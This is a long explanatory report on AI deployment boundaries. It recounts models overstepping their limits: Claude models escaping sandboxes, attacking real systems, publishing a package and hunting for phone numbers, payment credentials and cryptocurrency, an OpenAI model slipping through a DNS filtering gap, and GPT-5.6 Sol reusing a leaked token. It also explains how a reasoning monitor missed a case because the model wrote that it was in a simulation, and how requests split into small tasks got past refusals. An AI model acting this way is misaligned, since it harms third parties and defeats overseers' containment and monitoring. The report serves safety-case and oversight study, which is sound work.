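Anthropic took longer to find the January case because its first search, which covered 141,006 runs, missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages and found no other case as serious. METR has since agreed to investigate, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. Until METR reports, outsiders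 depend mostly on Anthropic's account.

A configuration check would very probably have caught the problem in all four cases, because the internet path was open. Anthropic says that carefully validating every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Such a check in January might have prevented more than one incident, because the early Opus 4.6 used the same path that a model used in one of the later cases.

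The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate counts attacks, so it measures how often the boundary's failure had visible consequences, not how often the boundary failed. Anthropic had declared that the machines had no internet access, so the boundary failed in every run with an open path to the internet, including any in which Claude never used it.

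### Two escapes at OpenAI

According to Anthropic's summary, the escape that prompted its search began when several OpenAI models exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. They then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. A configuration check would not have caught this vulnerability, because software can be flawed even when every setting is correct.

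OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks and redesigning its research networks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new controls should prevent a compromised program or service from opening a route to the internet by itself. It also describes removing potentially vulnerable shared services and reducing standing privileges, meaning access that an account keeps even when it doesn't need it. Many of OpenAI's workloads had not yet moved to the new environment when it published this account on 18 August.

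A month later, on 20 September, an internal research model also reached an outside network during a search task that was supposed to use an offline copy of the web, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It found a gap in the network filtering and contacted a public chatbot for help with a research question.

OpenAI discovered this escape much faster than Anthropic discovered its own. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports.

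A quick check might have missed this gap. If an engineer had tried to open an ordinary web page, the system would presumably have returned the stored copy, and the boundary would have appeared to hold. To find the gap, an engineer would have had to test the specific type of traffic it affected. The broken shutdown was easier to test for, because an engineer could have triggered a harmless alert before the run and checked whether the job stopped.

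In its safety case for the training, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect this one, but without a working shutdown, the connection stayed available for hours. According to IANS, OpenAI stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming. It also abandoned training the model involved and planned to start a new run.

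### Setup errors and models that exceed their permissions

A setup error lets an agent do more than the developer declared. A model exceeds its permissions when it does something its operator hasn't authorised, whether or not the system allows it. An employee who finds the payroll office unlocked still isn't entitled to read the files, though leaving it unlocked was also a mistake. Inspecting the network can reveal a setup error, but finding out what a model does with an open path requires giving it one and observing its behaviour.

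In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", reasoning that Claude had believed the real targets were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said.

The new assessment relied partly on resampling, in which researchers restart a model from some point in a recorded run, change the evidence it sees, and check whether its actions change. When the evidence that the environment was real was made clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another test, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of individual steps without the earlier conversation, and these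 copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the model had been during the incident.

Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had seemed to behave best because it stopped on its own, but when the researchers resampled its run, it continued the attack most of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

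The models can still reasonably be defended, because none of the four prompts said which systems were permitted targets and all of them misinformed Claude about the network. A person told "you have no internet access" might well assume that a strange website was simulated. Anthropic now tells testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies when the network settings are wrong.

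That defence is fairly good for the first few steps but poor for much of what followed. Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish its package, and it tried to get a phone number so that it could open one. It tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy the number, and when that failed it looked for an email provider that didn't require a phone number. It had reasoned early in the run that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, and a cautious agent would have stopped to ask.

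In tests by AISI, which had deliberately given the agents internet access, both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public, according to OpenAI. Inspecting the network would not have revealed a fault, because the connections were as AISI intended. But AISI hadn't told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet, and it named this as a possible contributing cause. A developer can't verify that an agent stays within its permissions unless those permissions are written down.

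### What the companies changed

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a sandbox and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before the harness carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before a run, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to get out. People should supervise this check closely, and it should run without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers should also confirm beforehand that the exercise has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for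 a solution somewhere it shouldn't.

The company then checked whether its monitors would have caught the July incidents. Its new blocking monitors detected the behaviour reliably, and Claude Fable 5's filters would have stopped all three incidents. A separate set of monitors, which review a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true and classified its actions as causing no real harm. Network traffic monitors don't have this weakness, because a connection to a real server is visible whatever the model writes.

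OpenAI no longer allows its frontier models to use the internet during training, Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new containment. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists the weaknesses they found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate.

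It is much better to find these holes in a test than in a training run. The findings also show how incomplete a list of known routes can be, even when a company has just had two escapes and is looking hard. If a later round finds nothing, OpenAI will know only that a particular model with a particular amount of computing failed to get out. It will need to repeat the test when it has a stronger model, which by then will already be running somewhere. Running an early version in a second sandbox, as Anthropic recommends, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

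OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, makes such tests continual. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's system now automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, it can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

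OpenAI can verify the 35 seconds before a run by giving the order and timing the result. But the halt is only part of the time that a model may spend outside:

time outside = time to detect + time to decide + time to halt

In September these three times came to roughly 15 minutes, 3 minutes and two and a half hours. A 35-second automatic halt would have cut the total to under 16 minutes, nearly all of it detection, so any large further improvement has to come from faster monitoring. A few minutes can matter, since 15 systems had installed Mythos 5's package within about an hour of its becoming public.

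### The weakened-sandbox test of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic also measures what its models do when containment is poor. For the September assessment, it built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In every case, the newer models first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

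In November it reported a different test of Claude Mythos 5.2, in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, against 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The two tests used different setups and counted different actions, so the fall from 30 per cent for Mythos 5.1 to 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2 doesn't show a tenfold improvement. The comparison with Mythos 5 is sounder because both figures come from the November test.

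The November test measures how often Mythos 5.2 crosses a boundary that it could easily cross. It doesn't measure whether the model could break out of a properly built sandbox if it tried. A more capable model could score better on this test and still be harder to contain. The score may also be too favourable if the model recognised some scenarios as tests and behaved more carefully in them.

Even if the 3.1 per cent rate carried over exactly to real work, it would be high for an agent that runs many times. If each run independently has a 3.1 per cent chance of a crossing, the chance of at least one in 100 runs is 96 per cent. At Mythos 5's rate of 39 per cent, the chance reaches 99 per cent in ten runs. Cybersecurity evaluations often involve thousands of runs, so a laboratory that left the same path open should expect Mythos 5.2 to use it.

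## Safety cases that rely on a deployment boundary

OpenAI's safety case for the training run that reached an outside network in September 2026 relied on the model having no live internet access. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that engineers in safety-critical industries wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues proposed that developers of the most advanced models should likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

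### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this sandbox has no route to the internet". Evidence establishes a fact that bears on the claim, such as the record of a test in which every attempt to reach an outside server failed. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, which here might be that the test covered every kind of traffic the machine can send. Large claims usually depend on smaller ones, so the case forms a tree with evidence under the lowest claims.

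A defeater is a reason a claim might be false or an argument might fail. One defeater for the sandbox claim is that the testers forgot DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into network addresses. OpenAI's model got out in September through a flaw in the DNS configuration, according to 日本時事新聞. A developer can deal with a defeater by showing that it is wrong, changing the system or narrowing the claim. If the developer can't do any of these, it has to estimate the remaining risk and explain why that risk is acceptable.

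### The boundary as an assumption and as a claim

A developer can treat a deployment boundary as an assumption and argue that the risk is acceptable given that only approved customers have access. The evidence then concerns what those customers might do. The developer can also claim that only approved customers have access, which needs its own evidence, such as tests of the login system.

The same boundary can be a claim in one safety case and an assumption in another. At a health firm, for example, clinicians might test the assistant's medical answers for accuracy and assume that it never gives tax advice. That assumption is reasonable if the engineers have a separate safety case for the filter that blocks tax questions. Otherwise, the clinicians' conclusion depends on an assumption that nobody has checked.

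The effect on the estimated risk can be large. If H is a harmful event and A means that the boundary holds, then

P(H) = P(H|A) · P(A) + P(H|not A) · P(not A).

Suppose approved customers have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a disaster with a model, and the chance rises to one in 10,000 if outsiders get in. If a safety case assumes the boundary holds, its risk estimate is one in a million. But the earlier example of an approved-customer programme with 2,000 users had an 86 per cent chance of at least one leak in a year. At that rate, the risk is about 86 in a million, even if all the evidence about approved customers is correct. If nobody has studied what outsiders would do, P(H|not A) could be anything up to 1, and the developer can't rule out a risk of 86 per cent.

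*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes these dependencies explicit for AI agents. It gives each layer of safeguards a contract with an assumption and a guarantee that holds with some probability if the assumption is true. Each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption.

One example is a robot that visits patients' rooms in a care setting. The first layer checks its plan against the caregiver's instructions and the rules, such as a ban on disturbing people at rest. The second uses sensors and other current information to check whether the robot is still within its operational design domain. The third controls its movements. If the robot leaves the domain, every later guarantee no longer holds, even if the robot is physically able to do the job.

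Bensalem and colleagues also argue that no single safeguard can certify all three layers, because the facts needed become available at different times. For example, nobody can know before the robot sets off whether a corridor will be dark when it arrives. Their claim that three layers are the minimum depends on how they divide up safety, but the point about timing applies to any boundary. A good safety case should therefore specify which assumptions the developer can check before release and which it can check only during use.

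### A claim tree for the health-only assistant

Suppose a firm plans to release version 4 of its health assistant on 1 January. It might claim that until 31 March, version 4 will keep to health questions when people use it through the firm's own app, without refusing too many legitimate ones. The firm could divide this into smaller claims:

- The safeguards work on the requests they receive.
  - Staff can consistently distinguish health questions from others.
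  - Ordinary off-topic requests rarely succeed.
  - Skilled attackers need considerable time to get through.
- Every request goes through the safeguards.
- The safeguards rarely block health questions.

The argument is that if the safeguards work and nothing bypasses them, off-topic answers will be rare. The last claim excludes an assistant that keeps off-topic answers rare by refusing nearly everything. Five of the claims are leaves, meaning they rest directly on evidence. The figures below are only examples.

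| Leaf claim | Evidence before release | Evidence only use can supply | Event that voids the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff agree on what counts as a health question in at least 97% of cases | Two people separately label 1,000 questions from a pilot | Kinds of question that nobody anticipated | The firm changes its definition, for example to include pets |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary off-topic requests gets an answer | About 3,000 varied off-topic requests with no failure | Whether real off-topic requests resemble the test set | The firm or its supplier changes the model, prompt or filter |
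| A skilled attacker needs at least two days to find a reliable way through | Timed attempts by outside red-teamers | How many people attack the assistant and whether they share methods | Someone publishes a method that works |
| Every request goes through the filter | A list of all routes to the model, and a test request sent through each | Logged answers that have no filter score | The firm adds a route, such as a partner's website |
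| The safeguards block fewer than 2% of health questions | Tests on questions from pilot patients | What a wider range of patients ask | The firm opens the app to a new group, such as parents of newborns |

The claim that every request goes through the filter is probably the easiest to test, and the claims about blocking depend on it. If a pharmacy's website connects directly to the model, the filter does not protect the pharmacy's customers, however well it performed in tests.

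The claim about skilled attackers has the weakest support, because the red-teamers' failure doesn't show that other people would fail. The firm could add a claim about a list of especially unwanted answers, backed by a domain certificate, but the certificate would cover only those answers.

The test of ordinary requests has a less obvious defeater. If the same employees wrote the test questions and the filter's training examples, they may have overlooked the same subjects in both. The firm could address this by asking outsiders to write some of the questions, or by taking some from the pilot.

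Doubts about the leaf claims also add up. If the firm is 95 per cent confident in each of the five claims but doesn't know how their failures are related, its confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75 per cent. Bensalem and colleagues use the same kind of lower bound to combine their layers. If the failures were independent, the firm's confidence in all five would be about 77 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole tree, the firm needs to be about 99 per cent confident in each leaf.

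### The external review of DeepMind's case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers don't share. DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming when used inside the company. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of these.

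Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed DeepMind's argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the non-profit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that aims for a case with no remaining credible doubt that could change the conclusion. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. They then checked the logic of each step, listed defeaters, mapped ways the model could cause harm, and wrote counter-cases, which argue against important parts of the original. They deliberately set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

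One of the reviewers' main findings was that DeepMind's paper "does not define a target deployment system or its boundary". They couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant only the model or also its memory, tools and guardrails. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Who could use the model and which systems it could damage depend on the answer.

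To continue, the review team wrote its own description of a plausible system with eleven components, including a memory store, a tool gateway, safety monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind's tests covered only one of these components, the language model.

The other components can supply what the model lacks. A model that can't work out where it is running could learn this from its prompt or from notes saved in earlier sessions. An employee might give it an account with far too many permissions, so it could reach a sensitive system without stealth. The reviewers therefore judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment.

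One proposal is to limit a safety case's claim to a specific environment with specific oversight. If a team used the model without that oversight, the case wouldn't apply. This would turn a vague assumption into a declared deployment boundary that someone could check.

Some of the review's other arguments are less convincing. The reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. To show that such harm doesn't require stealth, they cite a faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 and a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. CrowdStrike is a good example, but Knight Capital's losses were too small to meet the reviewers' definition.

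The reviewers also held the case to the standard for supporting a deployment decision, although they couldn't determine whether DeepMind had used it that way or published it as research. DeepMind had clarified the main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft. It had also identified several of the defeaters itself, and the reviewers praised its argument as unusually explicit. But even as research, the case needed to define the system, because otherwise readers can't tell where the conclusion applies.

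### When a case stops being valid

DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors of the tested models within four months. Barrett and colleagues objected that this limit was informal and had no measurable criteria. Developers are also trying to improve some of the abilities that, according to the case, the models lack. For example, an agent is more useful when it is aware of its surroundings.

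The reviewers want an AI safety case to state validity limits, the conditions under which it stops holding. These should specify the model version, the deployment context and capability thresholds. The case should also list events that require a new assessment:

- an update to the model
- a jump in capability found through continued testing
- a change in the scope of deployment
- new information about threats

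Finally, the developer needs a way to feed incidents, near misses and odd behaviour back into its estimate of the risk.

For the health assistant, the limits could be version 4, the firm's own app, adult patients and an end date of 31 March. Adding web search would trigger a new assessment even if the model and the filter stayed the same. A scientific report of a new way to disguise requests would also trigger one, even before anyone had tried it on this assistant.

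The product will keep working after its safety case expires, so the firm has to decide beforehand what it will do then, such as return to version 3, turn off the affected feature or close the service until it has repeated the tests. A driverless car similarly makes a safe stop when it reaches the edge of its domain. Without a plan, managers would have to decide while customers were waiting, and would probably be tempted to extend the old case.

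The firm may not know that its safety case has expired. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products depend on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice. A firm can reduce this risk by buying access to a fixed version, or by requiring its supplier to announce changes early enough to run new tests.

### Published templates

Lee and colleagues, most of them at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, offer reusable templates for building a safety case. They first classify the parts of a case as claims, arguments and evidence. Claims can be assertions, constraints or statements about capability. The five types of argument include comparisons and estimates of risk, and the seven families of evidence include experiments, expert judgement, formal proofs and data from use. These categories may overlap. A template arranges selected parts into a complete structure,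 while a "pattern" is a smaller piece of reasoning that developers can reuse for a recurring problem.

The paper provides patterns for four problems: abilities that developers discover only through testing, tasks with no agreed right answer, models that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold. It tests its approach on an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

For tasks with no agreed right answer, developers often argue by comparison. The health firm might claim that version 4 goes off topic no more often than version 3. This is easier to test than an absolute standard because testers can put the same questions to both versions. But Lee and colleagues note that the older system was often never formally certified. If version 3 was poor at staying on topic, matching it is very weak evidence that version 4 stays on topic.

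A different kind of template addresses deliberate misuse. In 2025 Joshua Clymer and colleagues published an example safety case for misuse safeguards, in which a hypothetical developer measures how much effort red-teamers need to get past the safeguards. The developer then estimates the risk by putting that figure into a model of how far the extra effort would deter real attackers.

As a simplified example, suppose 200 people a year want to use an AI model to build a weapon, and red-teamers need 30 hours to get past its safeguards. If 5 per cent of the 200 would persist that long, ten people would get through. If one in 1,000 of those who get through would succeed in building a weapon, the developer should expect 0.01 successes a year, or one in a century. If someone then publishes a method of getting past the safeguards in five minutes, all 200 may get through, and the estimate rises to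 0.2 a year, or one every five years.

This calculation turns hours of red-teaming into a risk estimate that a developer can compare with a risk limit and update while the model is in use. But red-teaming measures only one input, the 30 hours. The number of would-be attackers, their persistence and their chance of success are mostly guesses, and a tenfold error in any of them changes the estimate tenfold. The estimate is therefore a more reliable guide to how much a new jailbreak raises the risk than to whether the risk was low to begin with.

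### What OpenAI requires

Eight days after the September escape, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for its own safety cases. The guidelines call for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying things and receiving scores. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" for these documents.

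According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected training should pause automatically.

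OpenAI's policy of 18 November extends the reviews beyond training. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review, 日本時事新聞 reports. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. An internal safety group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

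Each move changes the deployment boundary. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think it can yet depend on a model's training alone to prevent harm. When staff start using the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The safety case for research relies on the model having no internet access, so it can't justify this wider use.

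OpenAI needs different evidence before staff use a model than before it releases one publicly. Before staff use, it tests whether the model tries to get round restrictions and how easy its behaviour is to monitor. Some of these tests replay records of staff programming with its coding tool. It also installs the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. Before a public release, it adds more tests, including some by outsiders for its most capable models.

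The three stages make it fairly clear when OpenAI needs a new safety case. The company would have to set the pass marks before seeing the results to make it equally clear when a case has failed.

### Whether general-purpose models are too unstable

Traditional safety cases depend on a stable design. Engineers build an aircraft control system to a specification, analyse how its parts can fail, and expect the same input to produce the same output. Lee and colleagues argue that modern AI meets almost none of these conditions. Developers discover a model's capabilities after training it, and a new prompt or tool can change its behaviour. OpenAI says that new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

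Barrett and colleagues add that engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can do this by testing a system only from the outside. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing would take about three billion independent tests without a failure.

These arguments, like Khlaaf's objection to assessing a model for every possible use, are weaker against a narrow claim, especially one with an end date. For example, a laboratory might claim that one sandbox, in its current configuration, has no open network route during this week's run. That claim is mostly about ordinary computers, which engineers understand much better than they understand the model.

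The laboratory should still name the model in its validity limits, since a sandbox that contains one model may not contain a stronger one.

Narrowing the safety case helps less with the ban on directing autonomous weapons, because even a case limited to one model, one customer and one week would need evidence from the weapon's controller.

A safety case can also be too narrow to be useful. A firm could truthfully claim that version 4 of its model refuses the 3,000 questions on its list, but customers want to know how it handles questions that aren't on the list. Ten safety cases for ten different uses leave every other use uncovered, so the developer still needs a mechanism that keeps the product within those ten.

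Frequent expiry also creates a lot of review work. The review of DeepMind's case took one person about four months of full-time work, spread over three calendar months, and produced only a first response. At that pace, outside reviewers would finish with one month left of a four-month validity period. A workable compromise would be to review the whole argument occasionally and rerun automated tests for the lowest-level claims that each update affects.

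### Who checks the case

OpenAI's senior managers can stop a run and probably know the system well, but they work for a company that wants the run to succeed. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers who write their own safety cases face confirmation bias and conflicting incentives. They recommend that the organisation, rather than named employees, be the author, so that criticism feels less personal and the organisation takes responsibility.

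Outside reviewers can be more sceptical, but they need enough access. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the strongest form of access would let trusted reviewers run their own tests, read transcripts and logs, watch the monitors in operation, and see what changes under different prompts or conditions. If that isn't possible, the developer should at least supply descriptions of the system and its deployment, sample logs, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that the controls were active in the setting the safety case covers.

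The reviewers who assessed DeepMind had little beyond public documents. They found no record of hazards with severity ratings, no numerical risk targets and no account of the remaining risk, but they couldn't determine whether DeepMind lacked these or simply hadn't published them. The reviewers accept that a company may need to keep some details secret. In that case it should say that the material exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

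OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessment protocols cover a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. On-site assessors could ask for the kind of document that the DeepMind reviewers couldn't find. Their independence will depend partly on whether, and how soon, they can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes.

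Lee and colleagues propose a more formal arrangement. The developer would build the case, and a government body or accredited third party would check that it is complete, that the evidence is authentic and that the controls still work. A registry would keep each approved version so that oversight bodies could see what had changed between versions.

A customer can do some of this checking without waiting for a registry. A hospital that wants to buy the health assistant could ask for the claim tree, send off-topic requests through every route it plans to use, and run a sample of its own patients' past questions to measure false rejections. The claim that a skilled attacker needs two days would be harder to check, because the hospital would have to hire skilled attackers and get the firm's permission to let them try.

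## Monitoring after release

Every claim in the health assistant's safety case needed some evidence that only real use can provide, such as what a wider range of patients ask. Developers get this evidence by monitoring the product for boundary crossings while people use it. Monitoring also helps them find customers who passed every check at sign-up but later broke the rules.

### From a flag to a ban

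Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides this work into five steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt and strengthen. A case in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report shows how the steps fit together. In May, Claude's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can help vaccine research, and the application suggested that civilians would do it. But the application named a military research institute as the site, so Anthropic investigated further, even though the classifier had apparently blocked every related exchange.

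The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer service. The platform sent its traffic through US servers and used a zero data retention service, under which Anthropic doesn't store conversations. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with governments and other affected AI companies.

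The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and its customers were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. It also changed its software to send biology requests to other models with looser safeguards. It had its own pre-release test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude by mistake. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator had described the job as reducing excessive refusals.

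### What a test before release would miss

Some breaches can't be detected from a single conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play product, and Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the payment scheme was visible within a conversation.

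A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for supplier searches, price requests and tender documents. Each request was ordinary, but together they showed an attempt to evade European trade controls. Splitting up the work also helped an Iranian malware developer. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the developer divided the job into small web-programming tasks across several sessions. A test of direct requests alone would have given a refusal rate of 90 per cent without showing that dividing the job worked.

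Monitoring also shows who the customers are, which testers cannot know before release. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for both civilian and military use.

New methods of attack also appear after release, sometimes while the attackers are still testing them. One AI laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its hidden reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the laboratory then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A monitor that quickly detects such a burst of requests could give the developer time to act before the main attack.

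### Three operations

| Operation | Boundary crossed | How the company noticed | Known duration | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software for a Russian drone swarm | Anthropic's bans on weapons software and unsupported regions | An internal investigation into suspected weapons work | Began in mid-May 2026, with no published end date | Banned the accounts and updated safeguards |
| Chinese dating apps | Anthropic's usage policy and regional ban | Not disclosed | At least two weeks in April 2026 | Banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies, Apple and Google |
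| A fake research institute run from Russia | OpenAI's ban on access from Russia, as part of a covert influence campaign | An investigation into AI-written social media posts | Not disclosed | Banned the accounts and published its findings |

The drone case is close to what two of the example boundaries prohibit, directing autonomous weapons and use by people in unsupported countries. According to Anthropic, a small freelance team in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. A small language model on board could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. Claude would not have directed the drones itself, so a ban on directing autonomous weapons might not have covered the work, but Anthropic's ban on developing targeting software did.

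The team hid its location by connecting through rented servers. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which had been used only for ordinary freelance programming. Anthropic gives no date for the ban, but its report covers activity the company disrupted up to August, so the project may have run for as long as three and a half months.

The third operation promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 articles sampled from the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere. The website was registered in February 2025, but OpenAI doesn't say when the ChatGPT accounts became active, so readers can't work out how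 long detection took.

OpenAI described a possibly longer campaign in October. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that operators using accounts that appeared to originate in Iran invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 articles under those names between July 2025 and October 2026. The articles span about 15 months, but their dates don't show when the operators began using ChatGPT. Threat reports would be much more useful for judging a boundary if they routinely gave the dates of the first known breach, the first flag and the ban.

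A banned user also keeps whatever the model has already produced. The drone team had saved its code in its own files. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The platform runs on local computers with a local model, so banning the consultant stopped further work with Claude but didn't affect the platform.

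### How much delay is tolerable

If breaches happen at a steady rate of r a day and the developer takes D days to detect and stop them, the number before the response is

N = r × D.

At 20 breaches a day, about 600 happen before the developer responds if the delay is 30 days, and about 40 if it is two days.

Whether 600 breaches are tolerable depends on the harm each one does. If a health assistant answers 600 questions about tax, the firm has paid for some unwanted computing and a few users may have received bad advice. The firm can then fix the filter. The dating apps were worse because they harmed new victims every day. Their personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, so each day of delay allowed roughly 169,000 more messages.

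A single breach of some boundaries can cause harm that can't be undone, as when a user obtains complete instructions for making a dangerous virus or a missile hits the wrong building. Even an instant alert comes too late if the answer has already reached the user or the weapon has fired, so the developer needs a mechanism that blocks the action beforehand. Monitoring can only help the developer find and close the gap that allowed the breach.

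Slow detection does more harm when operators return after a ban. Suppose an operator needs five days to set up new accounts after each ban. If the developer takes 30 days to find the new accounts, the operator is active for 30 days out of every 35, or 86 per cent of the time. If the developer takes two days, this falls to two days out of every seven, or 29 per cent.

### The breaches nobody found

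These calculations assume that the developer eventually finds every breach. Suppose instead that ten operations each cause two of the 20 daily breaches, and that the developer discovers only nine of them. With a 30-day delay, those nine operations cause 540 breaches before the developer permanently bans them. With a two-day delay, they cause 36. The undiscovered operation causes 730 breaches in a year either way, so responding 15 times faster reduces the year's total only from 1,270 to 766.

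No threat report can show how many operations of this kind exist. Companies also select which of their discoveries to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical misuse. For a separate study of cyberattacks, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. A rise in bans could also mean either more misuse or better detection.

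Tips from outsiders give some idea of what monitoring misses. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its September report this way. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, exposed one in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led to another in Kenya.

A developer could use such tips to estimate the total number of operations with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose its monitors find 80 operations and outsiders independently report 20, of which 10 are among the 80. The monitors have caught half of the outsiders' sample. If they also catch half of all operations, there are about 160 in total, of which about 70 are still undetected. The true number is probably higher, because a conspicuous operation is easier for both groups to find.

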